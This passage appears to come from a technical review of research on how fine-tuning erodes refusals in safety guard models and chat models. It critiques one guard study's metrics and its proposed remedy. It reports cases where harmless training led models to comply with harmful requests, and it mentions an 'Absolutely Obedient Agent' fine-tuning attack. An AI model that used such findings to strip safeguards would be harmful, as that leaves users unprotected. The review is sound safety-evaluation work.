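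Tsatsos compared four base models with the chat and reasoning models built on them. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. For the reasoning models, the cosine rule predicted that the frozen probe would keep 82–86% of the new model's class separation, but it kept 88–98%. A 30-degree turn therefore doesn't show that the frozen probe has stopped working.

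### Limits of the Fisher score

A low Fisher score can look like overlap when the classes are in fact far apart. Suppose each hidden state has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are 12 apart. The small deviations in all the coordinates add up, so a typical hidden state lies about √4096 = 64 from its class mean. The Fisher score is then

12 / (64 + 64) ≈ 0.09

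However, each class has a standard deviation of only 1 along the line that joins the two means. A probe along that line has a d' of 12, and a threshold halfway between the means misclassifies about one prompt in a billion. The original classes in the one-dimensional example had a Fisher score of about 2.5 but a d' of only 4. The Fisher score is therefore more than twenty times higher for the pair of classes that is less well separated.

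This makes it risky to compare Fisher scores between guards, whose hidden states may differ in width and spread. Comparing the same guard before and after fine-tuning is safer, but the score can still change for irrelevant reasons. If fine-tuning doubled the spread in every direction except the one between the means, the Fisher score would halve to about 0.05, while d' would stay at 12.

Small samples also inflate the numerator. With 40 prompts per class in the same 4,096 dimensions, two classes with identical true means would have sample means about 14 apart, because every coordinate adds a little random difference. The effect is usually weaker in real hidden states, which vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have coordinates. A tester can estimate it by shuffling the harmful and harmless labels and recalculating the distance. If the classes really differ, the original distance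 should clearly exceed the shuffled one.

### Measures of change

Displacement, cosine similarity and CKA compare each model's hidden states for the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. They do not use the harmful and harmless labels, so they cannot show whether the two classes are still separated.

Displacement is the average distance that a prompt's hidden state has moved:

displacement = mean of ‖h_after − h_before‖

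In the worked example, the class means moved by 3 in the shift, by about 2.8 in the turn, and by 1 when their values halved. Only the halving reduced the separation, even though it moved the means the least.

Cao and colleagues divide displacement by the distance between the original class means to make it comparable between models. In the chat models that refused less after fine-tuning, the hidden states at the content position had moved by a median of 0.54 times that distance. The frozen probe still separated the classes at that position as well as it had before.

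Hossain and colleagues also measure how much of the displacement lies inside a "safety subspace", a set of 32 directions taken from the original guard. They subtract each class's mean from its hidden states and combine the results with 32 copies of the difference between the class means, each multiplied by five. They then extract the 32 directions using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The enlarged copies are meant to dominate, so the first direction lies close to the line between the class means. The other 31 mostly capture differences between prompts in the same class, such as could arise from topic or length, so movement inside this subspace does not necessarily affect the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

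They call the share of movement inside the subspace the drift ratio:

drift ratio = mean ‖U(h_after − h_before)‖ / mean ‖h_after − h_before‖

Here U projects a vector onto the subspace. The drift ratio compares lengths, so the ratios for movement inside and outside the subspace don't generally sum to 1. If a hidden state moves 3 units inside the subspace and 4 outside it, the total movement is 5 by Pythagoras' theorem, and the ratios are 0.6 and 0.8. Squared lengths do add up, so a drift ratio of 0.6 means that 36% of the change by squared length, not 60%, lies in the subspace. Movement in a random direction would give a baseline ratio of about √(32/4096), or 0.09.

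Cosine similarity compares the directions of the old and new hidden states:

cosine similarity = (h_before · h_after) / (‖h_before‖ ‖h_after‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A shift common to all prompts can change it considerably without changing the differences between prompts. In Tsatsos's reasoning models, the cosine similarity with the base model fell to between 0.79 and 0.96, while the frozen probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

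Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among prompts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. The usual linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the original model's hidden states, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and Y holds the fine-tuned model's. The tester first subtracts each column's mean from its entries. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, the formula calculates the dot product of every pair of prompts in each model and compares the two tables of results. A value of 1 means the tables have the same pattern.

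Kornblith and colleagues explain that rotating all the hidden states or scaling them by one factor leaves CKA unchanged. Subtracting each column's mean also removes any shift common to all the states. CKA would therefore be 1 after the −3 shift, even though the old threshold then misses 84% of harmful prompts. It would also be 1 if the whole space rotated so that the class difference moved onto the second axis, although the frozen probe would then perform at chance.

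A high CKA doesn't even guarantee that a refit probe would work. In the 4,096-dimensional example, if fine-tuning made the two class means identical but left all other variation intact, no probe could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. With a very large sample, CKA would still be about 0.87, because the difference between the classes was only a small part of the overall variation.

### Known weaknesses of CKA

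CKA also depends heavily on the number of prompts. With few prompts and many coordinates, the standard formula gives high values even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random matrices and with brain recordings. They cite an approximation for random data that, when both models have P coordinates and the tester uses N prompts, simplifies to

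CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For two unrelated sets of random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, CKA is 0.98 with 64 prompts and 0.29 with 10,000. The score is high with 64 prompts because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Both tables of dot products therefore have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises the CKA score.

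Hossain and colleagues calculated CKA on 64 prompts and don't mention a correction. The true baseline for their guards could be well above zero, though 0.98 is not the right figure because real hidden states are less random than this example. For comparison, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models became stable at about 10,000 images.

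Murphy and colleagues recommend a corrected version of CKA that leaves out each item's similarity to itself. They compared image-recognition networks with brain scans of people who had viewed the same 720 images. When they shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the images, standard CKA fell only slightly, while corrected CKA fell to about zero. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports the same check on 25,000 samples, with a corrected CKA of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs.

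Gröger and colleagues correct similarity scores by shuffling the pairing between two models' representations many times, setting the zero point at a high percentile of the resulting scores, and rescaling so that perfect similarity remains 1. Earlier work had suggested that vision and language models grow more alike as they get larger. After this correction, most of that trend disappeared for CKA and similar global measures. For a guard, the tester would shuffle the fine-tuned model's hidden states so that each prompt's state from before fine-tuning is paired with a different prompt's state from after.

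Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) proved in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no formula can estimate CKA without bias from a limited sample, so some bias remains even after correction. They propose a related distance whose square can be estimated without bias. Their method also corrects for recording only some of a network's neurons, a problem that *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) analysed for CKA. Brain recordings need this second correction, but a tester with a guard's weights can read every coordinate and needs to correct only for the limited number of prompts.

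CKA can also be far too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a subset of the data far enough, even a single point, can sharply reduce CKA when everything else stays in place. For 64 prompts, their formula implies that moving one prompt's representation very far could reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.13 or less, if it started at a typical distance from the mean.

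They also tested this on a network that sorts images into ten classes, moving the hidden states of some images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell almost to zero, although the same linear classifier sorted more than 90% of the images correctly both before and after the move. Moving the hidden state of a single image out of 10,000 had a similar effect, but it had to move much further. Fine-tuning that pushed a guard's harmful prompts further from its harmless ones could therefore lower CKA while making the two easier to separate.

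In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained the network to raise or lower the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. This changed the CKA values drastically, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They note that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications, and advise using CKA with caution and alongside other measures. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) cites the criticisms by Davari and colleagues and by Murphy and colleagues, and proposes a modified version of CKA in response.

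## The experiment on Granite Guardian, LlamaGuard and WildGuard

The main direct evidence on guard models comes from a single study by Hossain and colleagues, published in June 2026 in a symposium series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a month after the preprint. They fine-tuned three guards on harmless instructions, measured refusals and hidden states before and after, and concluded that such training can destroy a guard's internal boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. Only one of the three guards clearly fits that conclusion, and that guard's results may come from a failed run.

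### Training and test prompts

The guards were Granite Guardian 3.0 with 2 billion parameters, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion (LlamaGuard in the study) and WildGuard with 7 billion. Each was trained on 2,000 random Alpaca examples for three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32, or about 188 weight updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. Cao and colleagues trained their chat models for 200 updates at a rate ten times as high.

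Hossain and colleagues tested each guard's behaviour on 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to sort the outputs into refusals, compliance and "ambiguous". Each output counts for 5 percentage points, so a change of two or three outputs could easily be chance. The test included no harmless prompts, so it did not measure false alarm rates.

The probe set for the hidden states has 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, including repeats. Only 38 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the harmless ones are distinct. The harmful prompts cover subjects such as ransomware, counterfeiting and fentanyl, while the harmless ones are all factual questions, so the two classes may differ in style as well as in harmfulness.

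They extracted the 32 directions of the "safety subspace" from the original guard's hidden states on this set and kept them fixed during training. Fifty-eight different prompts can vary along at most 57 directions: 37 among the harmful prompts, 19 among the harmless ones and one between the two classes. The 32 leading directions therefore capture most of the ways these prompts differ.

### Results before and after fine-tuning

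The hidden-state figures below come from the last layer. Safety drift, the numerator of the drift ratio, is the average distance hidden states moved inside the subspace.

| | Granite, before | Granite, after | LlamaGuard, before | LlamaGuard, after | WildGuard, before | WildGuard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 85% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 5% |
| Compliance | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
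| Ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 90% | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Fisher score | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Distance between class means | 12.19 | 0.00 | 12.34 | 9.97 | 11.03 | 7.94 |
| CKA with the original | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Safety drift | 0.00 | 48.64 | 0.00 | 45.99 | 0.00 | 17.21 |
| Drift ratio | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

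Hossain and colleagues say Granite Guardian collapsed completely, with the boundary between the classes disappearing and refusals stopping. They consider LlamaGuard partly degraded. They say WildGuard's safety subspace survived and the damage was in how the guard turned its hidden states into decisions. They propose a "specialization hypothesis" to explain why Granite Guardian fared worst: guards store the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle. They also argue that CKA and the Fisher score predict a guard's behaviour better than the distance its hidden states have moved does.

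The paper treats Granite Guardian's 100% ambiguous rate as a sign of collapse and recommends that rate as a diagnostic. But 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs were ambiguous before any training, more likely because the keywords did not match its normal verdicts than because it had mostly collapsed. The original LlamaGuard was also scored as complying with one harmful prompt, which is odd for a guard that writes only `safe` or `unsafe`, unless the scorer counted `safe` as compliance.

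LlamaGuard's refusals rose from one prompt to three. This may be chance, but Alpaca could also have caused it. Before training chat models on Alpaca for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed 1,902 safety-related examples from the dataset's 52,000. Hossain and colleagues say they followed that protocol, but they describe a random sample and don't mention removing these examples. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 73 of them. If some of them decline a request, a guard could learn to decline in ordinary sentences. Its keyword refusals would then rise even as it lost its verdict format. The guard's outputs would show whether this happened.

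### Granite Guardian's exact zeros

After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian has a value of 0.00 for CKA, cosine similarity, the Fisher score and the distance between class means. Damage from training would rarely produce zeros on all four, but they would all be zero if every hidden state were a list of zeros. The class means would coincide, making the distance and the Fisher score zero. Cosine similarity and CKA would become 0/0, and software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that this returns 0 instead of an error.

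A genuine collapse fits less well. If the guard had come to produce the same non-zero hidden state for every prompt, the distance, the Fisher score and CKA would be zero, but cosine similarity would be zero only if that state happened to be at right angles to the original ones. If the hidden states had instead become scrambled, standard CKA on 64 prompts would probably be well above zero, as it is even for unrelated random data.

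All-zero hidden states would also change the meaning of the drift ratio. If a hidden state ends at zero, its movement is the original state with the sign reversed, so the ratio of 0.77 would be the share of the original states' length that lay inside the subspace. It would not be evidence that training had mainly changed the directions most important to safety, as Hossain and colleagues concluded.

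The other figures are compatible with this explanation. A safety drift of 48.64 and a ratio of 0.77 would make the original hidden states about 63 units long on average. As a rough check, the total movement and cosine similarity of the same guard trained with the proposed remedy imply that the original states were at most about 67 units long. A failed run could also explain the lost refusals. A language model whose last hidden state is all zeros typically gives every possible next token the same score, so its output is meaningless and a keyword scorer would classify it as ambiguous.

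Two figures in the published version give conflicting evidence about whether a calculation failed. A chart of safety drift by layer has values at all four measured layers for LlamaGuard and for the Granite Guardian trained with the remedy, but only at the last layer for the ordinary fine-tuned Granite Guardian. Missing values are common when a calculation has failed. But a plot of Granite Guardian's hidden states gives the distance between the classes after fine-tuning as 0.04, not zero.

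However, that plot is hard to reconcile with the main table. The original distance is 20.39 in the plot but 12.19 in the table, and an ordinary projection onto a flat plot cannot lengthen distances. Some plotting methods also place identical points slightly apart, which could turn a distance of zero into 0.04.

Hossain and colleagues don't test whether the activations failed, so this remains an inference. They could settle it by checking the fine-tuned guard's raw hidden states for zeros and "not a number" values, which computers produce when a calculation breaks down. Another check, which needs only the original guard and the probe set, is to project the original hidden states onto the subspace and measure their average length there. If it is 48.64, and 0.77 of their full length, the fine-tuned states were almost certainly zeros. If the raw states are valid, repeated training runs would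 show how reliably the collapse occurs.

Outsiders cannot repeat these checks exactly because the team has not released its harmful prompts or the damaged weights. There appears to be no public code or independent replication, although the published version lists a project website. Alpaca and the three original guards are public, so others could still run a similar experiment.

The other two guards' hidden states also moved surprisingly far for such gentle training. Dividing safety drift by the drift ratio gives an average total movement of about 90 for LlamaGuard and 26 for WildGuard, or 7.3 and 2.4 times the original distance between their class means. In Cao and colleagues' chat models, the median movement at the answer position was 0.84 times the equivalent distance where refusals held up. Part of the contrast may come from the choice of layer, because the last layer determines the next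 token and Alpaca trains a guard to begin with something other than a verdict. A difference in numerical precision between the two measurements could also contribute, since the study doesn't state whether the original guards ran in 4-bit form.

### The specialization hypothesis

Testing whether concentrated safety information makes guards brittle would require measuring the concentration in each guard before fine-tuning, then checking which guards degraded most. Hossain and colleagues instead infer concentration from the drift ratio after training, which describes where the hidden states moved. They say that 77% of Granite Guardian's change lay in the subspace, but the figure is about 59% by squared length. The guard with the worst result was also the smallest and had a different base model from the other two, so comparing these three guards cannot isolate the effect of concentration.

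The hypothesis also relies on a comparison with ordinary chat models. Hossain and colleagues contrast Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with drops of about 55 points after harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca, a figure they attribute to Qi and colleagues. But none of the Alpaca results in Qi and colleagues' study is as large as 55 points.

Qi and colleagues gave chat models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5. After one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, this rate rose by 15.8 points for Llama 2 7B Chat and 26.3 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rise for Llama 2 was 24.9 points with LoRA and 46.1 points with the most aggressive training settings.

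The figure closest to 55 is a 54.2-point rise for Llama 2, which came from a deliberate attack. Qi and colleagues trained the model on ten conversations in which it took on the identity of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". They also scored the Alpaca models on AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, using keywords, a method closer to the one used on the guards. On that test, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose by only 5.2 points for Llama 2 and 19.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

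Later results show that chat models can change as much as Granite Guardian did. In one run by Cao and colleagues, full fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.7% to 84.4%. A probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in that model, so a model can lose most of its refusals without the boundary between the two collapsing.

### FW-SSR, the proposed remedy

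Hossain and colleagues propose a training method called Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization, or FW-SSR. It penalises movement inside the safety subspace while the guard learns from Alpaca:

1. Before training, the program computes the 32 directions from the original guard at each of the measured layers.
2. For each update, it takes a batch of Alpaca examples and a batch from the probe set. The Alpaca batch supplies the ordinary training loss, a measure of how badly the guard predicts the target text.
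3. It runs the probe prompts through both the original guard and the guard in training, and finds how far each hidden state has moved along each of the 32 directions.
4. It multiplies these movements by a set of weights, then squares them and adds them up to get the penalty.
5. It adds the penalty to the Alpaca loss and adjusts the guard to reduce the total.

In symbols, with h for a hidden state, U for the projection onto the subspace, F for the weights and ⊙ for multiplication one direction at a time:

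penalty = mean over probe prompts of Σ ‖F ⊙ U(h_now − h_original)‖²

total loss = Alpaca loss + λ × penalty

The sum runs over the measured layers. Every 50 training updates, the program re-estimates F from the average squared size of the current hidden states along each direction. Every 20 updates, it checks whether the Alpaca loss and the penalty push the guard's parameters in conflicting directions, raising λ if they do and lowering it if they agree.

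These are the results for guards trained with FW-SSR:

| | Granite | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 75% | 25% | 20% |
| Compliance | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 65% | 80% |
| Fisher score | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Distance between class means | 11.36 | 11.25 | 8.64 |
| CKA with the original | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Safety drift | 30.44 | 38.00 | 17.17 |
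| Drift ratio | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

Granite Guardian produces 15 refusals, compared with none after ordinary fine-tuning. If the ordinary run failed, part or all of that improvement is the difference between a failed run and a working one. LlamaGuard gains two refusals over ordinary fine-tuning, and WildGuard gains three.

The hidden-state results are also biased in FW-SSR's favor, because Hossain and colleagues measure the geometry on the same probe set that they use for the penalty. FW-SSR trains the guard to keep its hidden states in place for those prompts. A fair test would measure them on harmful and harmless prompts that were not used in the penalty.

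The adaptive λ can hardly have mattered in this experiment. The program calculates a new value, λ(1 − s/2), where s is the cosine similarity between the two directions of adjustment. It then moves λ only 5% of the way to that value, so λ changes by at most 2.5% each time. In a run of 188 updates, λ changes nine times, which could take it from its starting value of 0.1 to somewhere between 0.080 and 0.125.

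The weights in F depend only on the size of the hidden states, so they are not Fisher information in the usual sense. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a change, and calculating it requires gradients. A direction along which every prompt has a large value gets a large weight, even if harmful and harmless prompts do not differ along it.

A simpler penalty with equal weights and a constant λ might work as well. The introduction promises ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, but the paper contains none. The paper also does not report how well the guards learned the Alpaca task, although it says that FW-SSR preserves performance in the new domain. This matters because a penalty strong enough to stop a guard from learning anything would also keep its hidden states in place.

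### WildGuard's attack success rate

Hossain and colleagues tested WildGuard more extensively on four public sets of harmful prompts and used Llama Guard 3 to judge its outputs. The table gives the attack success rate for each version of the guard.

| WildGuard version | Overall | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% |
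| Fine-tuned | 17.1% | 27.0% | 18.8% | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| FW-SSR | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

The overall rates correspond to 36, 67 and 14 of 392 prompts, so the changes are probably not due to chance. They are harder to interpret, because the judge may not have counted missed detections. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a guard to answer requests, and a guard that answers more requests will write more harmful text even if it still recognises harm.

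The two behavioural tests also give conflicting results for the remedy. WildGuard with FW-SSR is safer than the original guard when measured by attack success rate (3.6% against 9.2%) but worse when measured by keyword refusals (20% against 35%).

Hossain and colleagues explain the low attack rate by saying that FW-SSR sharpened the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts instead of merely preserving it. The formula gives no reason to expect this, because the penalty is lowest when the hidden states have not moved at all within the subspace.

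Their numbers for WildGuard also conflict. In the text, the Fisher score rises from 0.118 to 0.153 and the distance between class means rises from 37.1 to 62.7. In the main table, the Fisher score rises from 0.97 in the original to 1.08 with FW-SSR, but the distance falls from 11.03 to 8.64. They don't explain why the two sets differ.

They also break the attack rate down by 22 categories of harm and say that fine-tuning raised it in 14, but their table shows a rise in 11, a fall in two and no change in nine. The percentages imply only 10 or 16 prompts per category, so the largest rise, from 10% to 40% for malware and hacking, is a change from one prompt to four. FW-SSR's only increase over the original, from 0% to 10% for physical harm, is a single prompt. Hossain and colleagues attribute this increase to a gap in the probe set, but a change of one prompt is too small to need an explanation.

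### Whether geometry predicts refusals

The next table sets the change in each guard's refusals after ordinary fine-tuning beside the hidden-state measures.

| | Granite | WildGuard | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in refusal rate | −85 points | −30 points | +10 points |
| Change in Fisher score | −100% | +4% | −24% |
| Change in distance between class means | −100% | −28% | −19% |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
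| Safety drift | 48.64 | 17.21 | 45.99 |
| Drift ratio | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The Fisher score and the refusal rate moved in the same direction only for Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard refused more often although its score fell, and WildGuard refused less often although its score rose slightly. CKA is the same for both of these models, so it cannot explain why their refusal rates changed in opposite directions.

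The distance between class means ranks the three guards in the same order as their refusals, and so does the drift ratio, even though it is based on movement. With three guards, any one measure has a one-in-six chance of matching that order by chance. Safety drift gets the order wrong, as Hossain and colleagues point out, but raw distances are hard to compare between guards whose hidden states differ in size.

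The paper's account of WildGuard is inconsistent. According to one passage, WildGuard's rising Fisher score shows that the subspace had not collapsed. According to another, its refusals fell because the geometry that separates the classes had eroded, and CKA and the Fisher score detected this. The distance between WildGuard's class means did fall by 28%, but the classes became more compact by about the same proportion, so relative to their spread they were about as far apart as before.

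Comparing ordinary fine-tuning with FW-SSR gives the paper's argument more support. In all three guards, FW-SSR produced a higher Fisher score and more refusals. However, it also produced less safety drift and a higher cosine similarity in all three, so these measures of movement track behaviour just as well. CKA tracks it slightly less well, because it stays at 0.83 for LlamaGuard.

Hossain and colleagues also recommend monitoring CKA and the Fisher score during training as an early warning of lost refusals. They report no measurements of these metrics or of refusals from partway through training, so the experiment cannot show whether the metrics would change before refusals are lost.

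## Refusal can fall while harmful and harmless requests stay separable

When a chat model refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, its hidden states may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may separate them as well as before. The refusal rate looks the same in both cases, but the repairs differ. The model has to relearn the distinction if it has lost it, and otherwise only has to start refusing again. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause of the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca, but they didn't test this.

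The evidence on this question comes from chat models, mostly in three studies from autumn 2026, so it may not hold for guards. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmless data, as did Guo, Chen and colleagues in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, while Lee and colleagues used harmful data.

### The 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (everyday instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Each run used 1,600 examples. They ran every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They also trained all the weights of two of the models on the three instruction datasets, which added another 18.

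They collected 720 harmful requests from the public sets AdvBench and HarmBench, and 720 harmless ones from parts of Dolly and Alpaca that they had kept out of training. A judge model labelled every answer to a harmful request as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. A second judge agreed with the first about compliance on 98% of the answers. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests it complied with, rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 84 of the 138 models.

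The type of training data made a large difference. In the seven models other than the mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K and MedQA mostly left compliance within a few points of where it started, although GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B gave a numbered plan after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on GSM8K.

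The next table gives the ranges for each model. Retention is measured with frozen probes, and 1 means no change.

| Chat model | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, refusals weakened | Retention at answer position, refusals held | Retention at answer position, refusals weakened | Retention at content position, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.89–1.02 | 0.27–0.34 | 1.00–1.06 |
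| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 | 1.01–1.03 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 0.69–0.96 | 0.44–0.49 | 1.00–1.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 0.42–0.94 | 0.33–0.37 | 1.03–1.13 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 0.46–0.93 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.97–1.04 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 13–36% | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.97–1.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 | 1.00–1.02 |
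| Qwen3 30B (mixture of experts) | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 54–84% | no such runs | 0.23–0.26 | 0.98–1.05 |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights trained | 3.1% | 41–71% | no such runs | 0.32–0.41 | 1.02–1.07 |

Separation barely changed at the content position, the last token of the request. In all 138 models, the frozen probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 and still classified at least 97.7% of the requests correctly at its old threshold. One version of Ministral 8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, yet the probe's AUROC in that model was 0.9992. Retention at this position was almost unrelated to the rise in compliance (a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order).

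At the answer position, just before the reply begins, median retention was 0.38 in versions whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in versions whose refusals had held. Retention had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the rise in compliance. In each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusals retained less than every version whose refusals had held. Where refusals weakened, the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores shrank to about half its original size. The scores also became about 30% more spread out, because some harmful requests moved much further than others.

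The fine-tuned models complied with most of the requests that moved furthest. Cao and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that the original model's average harmless request scored 0 and its average harmful request scored 1. At the answer position, the median score was 0.39 for harmful requests that the fine-tuned models complied with and 0.62 for those they refused. At the content position, the requests they complied with still scored 0.95.

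A lower score at the answer position makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. For example, the Alpaca-trained Llama 3.1 8B listed tools for scraping email addresses, a request whose score had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01. It refused to explain how to steal personal information, a request whose score had stayed near 1. But it also declined, with a warning, to explain how to culture antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* at home, although that request's score had dropped from 0.97 to 0.30.

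Any fine-tuning probably disturbs the answer position somewhat, because the model computes the first token of its reply there and every training example teaches it how to begin. To measure this general effect, Cao and colleagues fitted a frozen probe for a property unrelated to harm, whether a request was longer than the median for its class. At the answer position, this probe retained 0.58 of its separation in versions whose refusals had weakened and 0.72 in versions whose refusals had held. General disturbance therefore probably explains some of the harmfulness probe's drop to 0.38. Still, the harmfulness probe retained less separation in every weakened version than in any other version in all eight models, while the length probe did so in only two.

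The refit probe's median retention is 0.67, which indicates that the loss at this position is more than a rotation of the same information. A frozen non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, retains only 0.51.

### Differences between seeds and during training

Training the same model on the same data can give quite different results depending on the seed. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 59%, 34% and 47% of harmful requests after three runs on Alpaca that differed only in their seed. Across all combinations of model and dataset, compliance varied between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In four of the 40 LoRA combinations, some seeds weakened refusals by the 10-point standard and others did not. In one of these, Qwen3 14B trained on Code-Alpaca, the three versions complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of harmful requests, and their retention at the answer position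 was 0.51, 0.48 and 0.37. A before-and-after test therefore applies only to the weights tested, and a team that repeats the training has to repeat the test.

Cao and colleagues also tested one seed of each LoRA combination partway through training. These are the medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals:

| Training steps | Retention, content position | Retention, answer position | Rise in harmful compliance |
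|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 9 points |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 20 points |
| 200 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 22 points |

Most of the drop in retention at the answer position happened in the first 25 steps, when compliance had risen less than half as far as it eventually would. In the runs that kept their refusals, retention at that position stayed at about 0.84 throughout. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found a similar pattern in a related measure. The direction in hidden-state space associated with refusal turned most sharply early in instruction tuning, for example within the first epoch.

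This gives some support to the early warning that Hossain and colleagues propose for guards, although the evidence comes from chat models and a different measure. The warning would have to come from the answer position, since the content position gives no signal at any stage. It would also need a separate cut-off for each model, because Qwen3 32B kept 0.57–0.76 of its separation while its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points, whereas five versions of Gemma 3 12B kept only 0.42–0.50 while their compliance rose by no more than 8 points.

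Fine-tuning can also change the form of a model's output so much that comparing its behaviour before and after is no longer meaningful. Cao and colleagues ran the same LoRA training on a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons before it answers, but kept it out of their main results. After training on the instruction datasets, the model almost stopped reasoning, so the judges were comparing direct answers with answers that followed reasoning. The probes don't depend on generated text, and the separation they measured at the content position was 1.01–1.04 times the original. A tester would have the same problem comparing the behaviour of a guard that had stopped writing verdicts.

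### How much of the separation comes from wording

The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which makes an AUROC of 0.9987 less impressive. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, can pick up differences in subject and style. Lee and colleagues found that such a classifier separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, without using a language model. Cao and colleagues took 520 of their 720 harmful requests from AdvBench, but most of their harmless requests came from Dolly rather than Alpaca.

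One check compared only harmful and harmless requests with the same number of words. The results changed little, but this controls for length, not vocabulary. XSTest is a harder check because it contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones in similar wording. On these prompts, the versions with weakened refusals retained 0.96 of the original separation at the content position and 0.80 at the answer position, a much smaller difference between positions than on the main test set.

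Even before fine-tuning, the probes worked less well on requests from new collections. At the content position, the original models' probes separated the new harmful requests from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.83–0.96, and from OR-Bench's alarming but harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.67–0.93. After fine-tuning, median retention against the ordinary requests was 0.84 where refusals had weakened and 0.94 where they had held. At the answer position, the figures were 0.46 and 0.89. The main contrast therefore holds, although separation at the content position also declined on these requests, with AUROC falling by at most 0.07.

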